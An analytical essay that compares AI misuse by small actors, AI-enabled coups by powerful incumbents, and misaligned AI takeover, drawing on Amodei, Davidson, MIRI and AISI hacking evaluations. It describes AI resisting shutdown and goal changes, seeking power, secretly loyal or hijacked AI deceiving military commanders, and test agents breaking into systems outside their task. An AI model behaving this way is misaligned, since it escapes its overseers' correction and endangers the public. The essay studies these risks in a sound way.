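Developers set a separate threshold for models that could help someone invent a new weapon. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which reports the models' safety tests, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

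In the formula, help with a known weapon raises *s*, and help with a novel one could also raise *H*, because nobody would have stockpiled a vaccine or treatment for it.

The finding about well-resourced groups is weak evidence about the loner in Amodei's argument, because a group with money, trained staff and a laboratory can check a model's answers and discard the wrong ones, which the beginners in the trial often could not do. A future group like Aum Shinrikyo might count as well resourced if it hired better scientists, but so would a state weapons program. This kind of evidence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about biological weapons than to rank small actors first.

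### Cyberattacks

AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is better documented. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests what a model can do by itself once someone has told it to attack. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

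The following month, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company simulation in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

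No beginners took part in these tests, but in one respect the results bear on beginners more directly than the laboratory trial does, because a model can do most of the work in a cyberattack, whereas in biology the person has to do it by hand. The user still needs some skill and money. In the simulations, the model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Each attempt could also use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance kept improving up to that limit. A state that can pay for more computing may therefore get more out of the same model than a lone hacker can.

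The simulated networks were also easy targets, because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

The number of people with access, *N*, is growing too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos, was already on general release. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that short, keeping a model from the public delays access to its level of hacking skill by less than a year.

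Sceptics can fairly reply, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* does, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. A short period without a catastrophe can't rule out a rare one, but it is some evidence that giving many people a capable model does not quickly produce one.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in doing so. Amodei thinks defense has at least some hope of keeping up with attack in cybersecurity if people invest in it properly. He is more pessimistic about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organize quickly on a huge scale.

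He also expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological ones. This complicates the case that small actors are the larger danger, because the evidence that AI can do much of the attacker's work is strongest for cyberattacks, where *H* is lowest. *H* is highest for biological weapons, but the evidence that AI helps beginners is weakest there.

### Few people try

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI to commit mass murder may not do so. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack could infect the attacker, offers little to people with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at a particular enemy. It might also take months of patient work, even with an AI giving instructions at every step.

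The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that few people seriously attempt destructive acts and most who do are bad at it. Otherwise, he argues, the world would already look very different, even without AI. This is a strong point, because plenty of destructive acts require no expertise and hardly anyone commits them.

In reply, Amodei points out that the motives of disturbed people can change, and that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will spend a lot of time and effort on an attack. He would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over a few years and across millions of people, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

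That is true, but we still don't know how often the motive will arise. In the worked example, if AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed but attempts happen only once every five years, a tenth as often as assumed, expected deaths return to 2,000 a year. Past attacks offer some guidance about *t*, but there have been very few, and none of the attackers had a tireless AI expert to help them. An estimate of *t* is therefore mostly a judgment about human nature, and a confident ranking of small actors above every other danger depends more on that judgment than on any experiment.

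### Heavy tails and extinction

Mowshowitz answers his own objection by arguing that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, so the first competent attempt that succeeds could be catastrophic.

If deaths from attacks follow a power law, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant. If α is 1, attacks ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, and each tenfold range of sizes accounts for about the same number of deaths. If α is less than 1, the largest attacks account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call power-law distributions heavy-tailed.

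The poor record of past attackers is less reassuring than it looks, because rare attacks can account for most of the deaths. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills 10 million. The average attack then kills about 100,000 people. Someone who had seen 50 such attacks would have about a 60% chance of never having seen the deadliest kind, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that these attacks are a minor problem.

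Mowshowitz asserts the power law without estimating its exponent, α, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate it. Death tolls from wars and political repression can also vary enormously. A heavy tail is a good reason not to dismiss small actors, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than governments.

Misuse by small actors doesn't make extinction likely. A small group could cause the worst disaster in history and still leave billions of people alive. A pathogen that killed most of the people it infected would still have to reach remote islands, isolated communities and everyone who had shut themselves away. A hostile AI system might look for survivors and change its plans when they found a defense, which a pathogen could not do.

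Amodei describes one way a biological attack could go further. In 2024, a group of scientists warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. The scientists thought mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades, though they were very uncertain about the consequences. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI system could shorten that time and help someone make the bacteria.

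He adds that this would take AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. That weakens the claim that small actors come first, at least for anyone mainly concerned with extinction. Models may soon be able to help an amateur with a known pathogen, but by the time they can help one create mirror life, a misaligned system or a would-be dictator may also be able to use those abilities.

### Sooner than misalignment

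Attacks by small actors may well come before an AI takeover if they require less capable AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects roughly that order. He thinks serious cyber risks have already arrived, biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own "may not be far behind".

How much this head start matters depends on its length. In the worked example with tenfold uplift, small actors have about a 2% chance of a successful attack each year. A ten-year head start would give them an 18% chance of at least one successful attack before misaligned AI became a serious threat, but a two-year head start would give them only about 4%. If Amodei is right that the dangers will arrive in quick succession, coming first adds little to the total harm from small actors. The order still affects what to work on this year, because defenses need to be in place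 before an attack.

The danger that comes first isn't necessarily the larger one. Amodei writes that biological weapons made with AI could threaten millions of people, but that AI systems acting on their own could, in extreme cases, threaten all of humanity. At 20,000 expected deaths a year, the total for small actors over a decade would be 200,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance that misaligned AI kills all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, even if that danger arrives ten years later. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would expect 8,000 deaths from misalignment and would consider small actors the much larger danger.

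## The case that powerful incumbents are the larger danger

Someone who wants to kill a large part of a country's population usually lacks the skill. An aspiring ruler can hire skilled people, but needs thousands of them to carry out orders that many would think wrong or illegal. People who rank powerful incumbents as the larger danger expect AI to remove the need for all those people to cooperate.

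Those who consider powerful incumbents the larger danger include Amodei, who also made the most detailed case about small actors. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that misuse for seizing power deserves more worry than misuse by individuals and small groups, "likely substantially more so".

### The power to refuse

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy, and engineers to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, stall or leak. In mature democracies, officers seldom attempt a coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

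In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why that expectation matters. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it will. Few of them want to fire on their comrades, so most want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the generals together, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A small minority can win this way if the coup's opponents never find out that they are the majority.

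People plotting a coup have to persuade or frighten soldiers into obeying them, but whoever controls a military robot's software can choose whose orders it follows. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of these robots could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

People can also limit a ruler who has already won power by refusing to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. With capable enough AI, a ruler could replace people who stopped cooperating, and eventually even his own allies.

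People's ability to refuse orders is a weaker check on power than it may sound. Most of those ordered to carry out the state massacres of the twentieth century obeyed. But refusal has protected some countries, and those countries have the most to lose if it disappears.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would raise the risk of a coup: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

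AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. Heads of state and chief executives like staff who do as they are told, and they have the authority to ask for AI systems that do the same. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers at an AI company want to set ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff. Managers object that the limits would slow work down, so the system follows any legal instruction. If the chief executive later told it to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, it would comply, because no law forbids that.

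It is also hard to specify when an AI system should disobey. A rule to follow the law gives little guidance in a crisis where a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

Secret loyalties face more technical obstacles. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent model unnoticed, since the work would involve many people who might talk. Automated AI research would remove those people, but Davidson told Filan that plotters would still have to worry that someone might test a stored copy of the model years later with a better method. Because a company's general model wouldn't fly the drones itself, it would also have to help design hundreds of specialized military systems that all stayed under the plotters' control, while contractors and military reviewers looked for flaws. Davidson admits that this might be impossible.

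Exclusive access to the best AI matters even if no government or army has installed much AI. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could use it to design weapons, hack their opponents or plan a political campaign. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI developers, and they think automated research could then help the leader extend its advantage. Within each company, safety rules might stop most employees from using the AI's most dangerous abilities, while the chief executive demands an exemption.

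In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a company uses an AI system that nobody outside the company can use. They expect companies to keep some of their best systems in-house, perhaps permanently, because a system that speeds up AI research may be worth more to a company if it is used for that research than if it is sold. They write that governance of this internal use "appears absent", and they fear that a company could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

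That is a scenario, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their own models. They found no public evidence either way on whether companies scrutinize internal systems less than public ones. The rules have also changed since they wrote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei mentions transparency laws in California and New York, which Anthropic supported as a way to make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results.

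Exclusive access has so far been brief, at least in hacking. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff and selected partners in April 2026, but OpenAI soon released a comparable model to the public. A lead of a few weeks would matter much more if AI were improving itself quickly.

### Three routes to power

A plotter with these advantages could take over the state's automated forces, build a private force, or use an office he already holds to dismantle the checks on his power.

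The state's automated forces might come under the control of a leader they were designed to obey, a developer who had given them a secret loyalty, or someone who hacked them. Only part of the army would need to be automated, provided the rest did not intervene.

Building a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes many people. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that has replaced its employees with AI and owns factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack key officials and then patrol the capital. This route doesn't depend on the military adopting AI, but it requires an enormous technological lead and a government that lets one company build up so much industry.

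Dismantling checks on power from within requires the least new technology. An elected leader could use AI to plan election campaigns, watch opponents and find laws under which to prosecute them. Davidson and colleagues sketch a version in which the leader then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, and uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature. Elected leaders have already dismantled democracies without AI, and Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest case. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

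### A president and an army of robots

Davidson described to Filan how a coup could unfold. Tension rises between the United States and China, and the US military hurries to deploy robots that can replace soldiers. The president says the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. He can present this as nothing new, since existing military drones don't check whether an order is legal before following it.

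Critics object that the president could use the robots to stage a coup. But he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing people who cross him, and he gets his way, perhaps without breaking any law.

For a while, little seems to change. Then the president starts to ignore limits on his power, and people protest. He sends the robots to clear the streets, an order human soldiers might have refused. He replaces uncooperative officials with AI systems and jails a few people who defy him. Each time he gets away with it, more people conclude that nobody can stop him.

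This president's plan was obvious, so he didn't need a brilliant AI strategist. He did need large numbers of robots that could do a soldier's job, and a decision that they would obey him personally. His opponents had their best chance to stop him while the military was still deciding how to program the robots, but at that point their warnings would have sounded far-fetched.

At that point, the story assumes that the president can already punish his critics and override objections from Congress, the courts and senior officers. Such a president has partly escaped their control before the first robot arrives. The scenario is therefore better evidence that AI could complete a slide into dictatorship than that it could start one.

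### How large a danger

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups were "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. He thinks additional effort would do more good on coups than on AI takeover because so few people work on coups. He also ranks coups above bioterrorism and AI-assisted hacking, though he says he hasn't thought about the comparison with terrorism in depth.

His argument is largely about motive. Very few people want to kill everyone, and nearly everybody with power wants to stop those who do. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI without having to steal it.

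He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, similar to his estimate for AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". He considers it fairly likely that a few companies will control extremely capable AI. He is less sure that a leader would try something as blatant as a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Multiplying about 40% for each of these two steps gives 16%, which he treats as roughly 10%. He wonders whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or a president could carry out a coup. The estimate is too rough to show whether coups are more or less likely than AI takeover.

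Applying the formula for small actors to incumbents helps show where the evidence on the two groups differs. Suppose 50 people could attempt an AI-enabled coup, one in 100 of them tries each year, and one attempt in 50 succeeds. That gives a 1% chance of a successful coup each year, or about 18% over twenty years. These numbers are invented, but they show that a tiny group can pose a large risk if its members are fairly likely to try.

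Researchers can test how much AI helps a beginner, but they can only guess how many small actors will attempt an attack. There is more evidence about how often people attempt coups. Davidson and colleagues count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which shows that many people are willing to seize power. But nobody can run a trial to find out how much AI would improve their chances.

A coup might also do harm for much longer than an attack, if AI loyal to the ruler kept him in power indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues add that a coup in the country with the best AI could lead to control of the rest of the world. Davidson doubts that the United States would dominate other countries so completely if power within it remained divided, because rival American companies would compete to sell AI abroad and keep prices down. A dictator could make them all charge as much as possible,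 and could give other countries no more than he had to.

### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power by how much they worry him:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party**, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance state.
2. **Democracies with advanced AI**, because these tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people.
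3. **Other undemocratic countries with large data centers**, because they could seize the machines and run advanced models on them, even though they can't build such models themselves.
4. **AI companies**, because they control the models, know most about how to use them, and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Amodei's ranking covers more than coups. The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so he mainly fears that AI will make its rule permanent and help it dominate other countries. Davidson and colleagues worry more about people taking power they don't already have, which is one reason they treat the leaders of AI projects as a main threat.

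Amodei runs an AI company and competes with Chinese ones, which could affect his ranking. He admits that it is awkward for him to discuss the danger from AI companies. He ranks them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. That is a real obstacle, but it would be smaller if automated companies could do most of the work in secret, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

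In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives more weight to the danger from companies. He notes that some, such as the East India Company, have come to resemble states, and he doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control of advanced AI.

### What governments already do with AI

There is better evidence that AI helps existing governments control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems across ten stages, from the original idea to current use, using public sources such as journalism, procurement notices and technical audits.

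| System | Where | Purpose | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license plate cameras | United States | Policing | Police often gave vague reasons for searches, so audits had little effect |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Policing | Operators had wide discretion over how to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city dropped it after bias audits |
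| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly checked targets for 20 seconds; the army says they verify them against international law |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | It combined many kinds of personal data, and simple rules determined detentions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests |

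Sania and colleagues found that democracies and autocracies both had features that assist authoritarian practices, in different combinations. Weak oversight and the reuse of administrative data for policing, for example, did not depend on the type of government. Sania and colleagues had expected the features to differ greatly between the two.

The study identified features that could help a government repress people, but it did not measure how much repression each system caused, and it left the features that might prevent abuse for later research. This seriously limits any comparison between governments. For example, Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found it was biased and abandoned it, while Moscow's system kept expanding. Sania and colleagues also chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or controlling information, so their sample can't show how common the problem is.

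The six systems show how governments and police forces can use AI to extend control they already have, but none of them put anyone in power. They are relevant to the gradual dismantling of checks but provide little evidence about robot armies or secret loyalties. Most of them also still rely on people to make the arrests or fire the weapons.

Two of the cases do bear on the power to refuse. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, people can be part of a process and still provide almost no check on it, so that power may weaken well before machines replace anyone. The Xinjiang system used simple rules to decide whom to detain, so a government doesn't need very advanced AI to carry out mass repression.

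### Reasons to doubt it

Anyone plotting to seize power with AI would probably face rivals who also have powerful AI. Amodei accepts that rivals could resist if their AI were about as good, but he fears that a leader in AI could use each generation of models to build the next and become impossible to catch. So far, competitors have caught up quickly. In AISI's hacking tests, even open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. This makes a company coup or the conquest of the world look less likely.

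It does less to protect people from their own government. If several countries have equally good AI, Amodei notes, each can still repress its own citizens. In Davidson's example of the president with the robot army, other Americans might have excellent AI, but they couldn't install it on the government's robots.

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI from conquering another. He says the AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by propaganda and surveillance might never present a clear moment to retaliate. The argument about propaganda and surveillance is more convincing because it doesn't require a breakthrough in finding submarines.

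The slow pace of military procurement is probably a bigger obstacle. Davidson and colleagues agree that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but they expect competition between countries to overcome that caution, especially in a crisis. They also note that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. In past coups, a few battalions could win because other soldiers thought resistance was hopeless. But if a president's robots were only a small part of the army, the human soldiers might well decide to fight them. Slow adoption offers more protection against a sudden coup than against a gradual one, because it wouldn't stop a leader from replacing civil servants or using AI for surveillance.

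Seizing a state also takes more than intelligence. A plotter needs weapons, factories and communications, and has to persuade enough people that resistance is pointless. Davidson thinks AI is already good at persuasion, though he couldn't remember the details of the studies he was recalling. He expects AI to take longer to get good at political strategy, because it is hard to train a model on plans whose results are slow to appear and difficult to judge. This objection applies most to a company, which would have to acquire physical power in secret, and least to a president, who already has most of it.

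Finally, no AI-enabled coup has happened, but this is only weak reassurance, since no army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots. Older cases suggest that private coups are difficult. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to take over its country, and when the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched towards Moscow, he gave up on the way. But arms manufacturers have needed soldiers to use their weapons, and Prigozhin had only a small part of Russia's armed forces. AI might remove the need for soldiers without doing much to help a group that controls only a small part of a country's forces.

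### Who decides that a lawful use is misuse?

A power seizure is illegitimate by definition, but the president in Davidson's story might break no law until late in the process. Davidson told Filan that current US law might fully allow programming military robots to obey the commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the purpose of the Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military. But the framers did not plan for robots, and Filan observes that the Supreme Court tends to focus on the text.

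Amodei raises the same problem about surveillance. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to work out which citizens were loyal. American agencies can also buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk.

If the government decides what counts as misuse, it will rarely include its own actions. The definition used by Shah and colleagues effectively gives the decision to the developer instead. A company could then call an elected government's policy misuse because it disliked the policy, or approve a crackdown because it liked the government. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate", whether or not the law allows them. Many people would agree with him, but nobody elected him, and a company strong enough to impose its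 limits on a government would also be a powerful incumbent.

Courts are an obvious safeguard, but leaders who dismantle democracies often fill them with supporters first. Davidson and colleagues also consider training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but a system would then need some way to interpret unclear laws. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains enormous power. If a committee has the final say, the committee could stage a coup of its own. If the system relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole.

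Filan worries that machines might instead follow the law too faithfully. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which a law-abiding robot army would presumably have put down. Davidson agrees that the problem is difficult and says it is unavoidable, because a government that automates its army has to decide in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis.

One possible test is whether the people who lose from a use of AI can still reverse it. Voters can remove a government that uses AI to collect an unpopular tax, but they may be unable to remove one that uses AI to track the opposition's organizers. Someone would still have to apply this test, but they could do so without agreeing with the government or company using the AI.

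The danger is larger if it includes lawful entrenchment as well as illegal seizures of power. Nobody has yet used AI to seize power illegally, but governments such as China's have already begun using it to entrench themselves lawfully.

### Outsiders with good hacking tools

As hacking ability spreads, people outside government might also attempt AI-enabled coups. Many military robots could share the same software, so one flaw might let an attacker disable or control a large number of them. An outside group with a good open-weight model might find such a flaw before the army fixed it. But the army would have access to models at least as good and could start looking earlier.

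If Singh is right about how coups work, the attackers would have to convince soldiers and officials that they had won, as well as control the machines. An unknown gang with a hundred stolen drones would find that difficult, but a popular colonel, or a politician who had narrowly lost an election, might manage it with the same drones.

Hacking could make the bluff more convincing. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the military relies on a single AI system for strategic advice. Senior officers use restricted hacking tools to take it over and have it tell every commander that the rest of the armed forces already support the coup. If equally good tools were public, junior officers or civilians with a few friends in the army could try the same thing. They would be small actors, with little official power and few resources, attempting a kind of coup that had previously been open only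 to people near the top.

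## The case that misalignment outranks both kinds of misuse

A president's obedient robots and a chief executive's secretly loyal AI both require someone who can make AI do what he intends. People who rank misalignment first doubt that anyone will be able to do this with AI far more capable than humans. If they are right, a would-be dictator who builds such a system will be no more able to control it than anyone else.

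The best-known holders of this view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, which Soares described to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as AI better than the best human at every mental task. He meant the title literally, as the most likely outcome of building superintelligence. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

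### Why nobody could steer a superintelligence

MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to explain what it means for a machine to pursue a goal. Stockfish doesn't need feelings about chess to play relentlessly for a win, and it changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in the way. MIRI expects any AI that can complete long, difficult projects to behave similarly, because such projects keep running into obstacles. People who try to change the system's goal would be an obstacle, and so would a shutdown, since a system that is off can't finish its project.

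This persistence would be useful if developers could choose the goal, but MIRI thinks they can't. Developers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in a new situation.

Researchers divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic. In stories about a badly worded wish, the wish at least determines what happens, but MIRI thinks developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence.

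On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared training to evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but it stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what evolution favored and what people pursued became a large one when technology gave them more options. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* gives an AI example, in which a system trained to make people express approval gains more power and drugs them so that they express happiness.

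Testing may not reveal how an AI system would behave if it could take over, because a system that can't may behave well for reasons that disappear once it can. MIRI argues that, similarly, you can't learn whether a person would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Adler's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and then they get one attempt.

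MIRI expects people to lose any conflict that followed. It imagines a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but they would probably still develop weapons and machinery that nobody else could match. People might then die because the system needed their resources, because they could build a rival system, or because its factories made the planet too hot to live on.

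Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Few researchers claim to know how to verify a superintelligence's goals, and MIRI quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no solution for controlling one. But a method that nobody can guarantee may still work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98%. The comparison with evolution is also fairly weak, because nobody guided evolution toward particular human values, whereas developers can notice a bad result in a weaker system and try again. MIRI's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to stronger ones.

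### The terrorist and the dictator

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, lists loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in as separate dangers. It describes only loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence in the near term.

The argument for ranking misalignment above misuse by small actors is mostly about severity, since even a very deadly pathogen would probably leave survivors. Designing a weapon that could kill everyone might well take a superintelligence, which a terrorist would be no better at controlling than its developers were.

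The argument for ranking misalignment above misuse by powerful incumbents is that they wouldn't control a superintelligence they built. MIRI says that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be just as deadly if a democracy built it as if a dictatorship did. It also says that whoever builds an ASI doesn't "have" it; instead, "the ASI has you". In the subtitle of an essay announced on the website Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre likewise says that such systems would "absorb power, not grant it".

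Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described to Rodriguez a future in which a few companies each run a million copies of their best systems, so the values of perhaps ten minds determine almost everything. Kokotajlo says that, at present, nobody would choose those values, because nobody has solved alignment. Someone worried about coups would instead expect the companies' leaders to choose them.

The same reasoning applies to secret loyalties. Loyalty to one person is a goal like any other, so a training process that can't reliably make an AI system care about humanity can't reliably make it care about the chief executive either. "Obey this person" may be easier to specify than everything people value, which would help with outer alignment but not with inner alignment. The system might appear loyal in every test, then stop obeying the chief executive once it no longer needed him.

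MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, treats concentrated power as a real concern, separate from extinction. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. But he questions whether it makes sense to talk about controlling one.

Reistad, however, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted policing could sustain a totalitarian state with much weaker AI than misalignment would need to cause extinction. This is a good objection to the idea that misaligned AI would always take control before a dictator could. MIRI could answer that the dictator's rule would last only until somebody built a superintelligence, which is likely if rival countries are racing to build one. It is less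 likely if the dictator controls all those countries and bans superintelligence.

The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a different objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI ever escapes control. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also argues that some alignment research makes matters worse by speeding up dangerous capabilities. A reader could accept his argument and agree with MIRI that nobody should build superintelligence without ranking misalignment above misuse.

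### Is power-seeking inevitable?

Amodei takes misalignment seriously but objects to the claim that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says people who make this claim mistake a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". He thinks they assume an AI system will pursue a single narrow goal with total focus, whereas the models his company studies are far more psychologically complex.

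In one of several replies that Mowshowitz collects, Yudkowsky says that the number of goals makes no difference. He and others talked about a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips because the example was simple, but one that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would have just as much use for the world's resources. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for nearly any goal, especially to a system that isn't yet sure what its goals will be. He expects the complicated psychology of current models to fade as they become more capable, because he sees it as a way of coping with their limitations.

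Harlan Stewart, another critic, complains that Amodei has reversed the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company developing a technology that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't, instead of asking its critics to prove that it will.

Yudkowsky's reply addresses the number of goals better than it addresses focus. An AI system may have the information that more computers would help it finish a program and still just write the program, because training has shaped it to work on code rather than look for computers. Many capable people also pass up chances to gain power. MIRI's defenders can answer that a system that takes such chances would achieve more, so some developer will eventually build one. That may be true, but the argument then depends partly on a prediction about developers, who might be able to agree not to build such a system.

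Amodei's own position is closer to MIRI's than the dispute suggests. He says that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together are "a recipe for existential danger". He also doubts that good AI systems could reliably keep bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the methods might all fail together. Stewart's point about the burden of proof is a good reason for caution even if Amodei is right about the evidence. But it doesn't settle the ranking, which depends on how likely misalignment and coups each are. Misalignment outranks everything else if its probability is 90%, but at 5% other risks could rank as high.

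In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test. The incident shows that current AI can cause unauthorized harm while carrying out a task, and that a leading developer can fail to contain it. It doesn't show that the agents had any lasting aim of gaining power, and people regained control. That recovery would not reassure MIRI, which warns that the first systems to show a dangerous behavior are usually bad at it, leading some observers to dismiss the behavior too early. But if weak systems are such a poor guide to strong ones, the break-in is also limited evidence that a superintelligence would turn against people.

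### Mass death, lock-in, AI rule and extinction

The outcomes differ in how many people they kill and in whether anyone could later undo the damage.

| Outcome | Most likely cause | Who is left | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death with recovery | An attack by a small actor, or a war | Most people, or at least many | Good, though it might take generations |
| Lock-in under human rulers | A power seizure | Anyone from nearly everybody to a chosen few | Poor, but hard to rule out |
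| AI rule | An AI takeover that spares people | Depends on what the AI systems pursue | Only if the AI systems allow it |
| Extinction | An AI takeover, in MIRI's view | Nobody | None |

Even after a terrible pandemic, the survivors would have farmland, libraries and children. Their descendants could eventually build a world as good as the one before the pandemic.

Lock-in is permanent by definition, but nobody can tell at the start whether a human regime will achieve it. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years, though its leaders had promised a thousand. AI might remove some of the usual reasons regimes fall, such as disloyal soldiers and the death of a leader whose knowledge nobody can replace. But the rulers would still be people, who might quarrel, change their minds or have kinder heirs.

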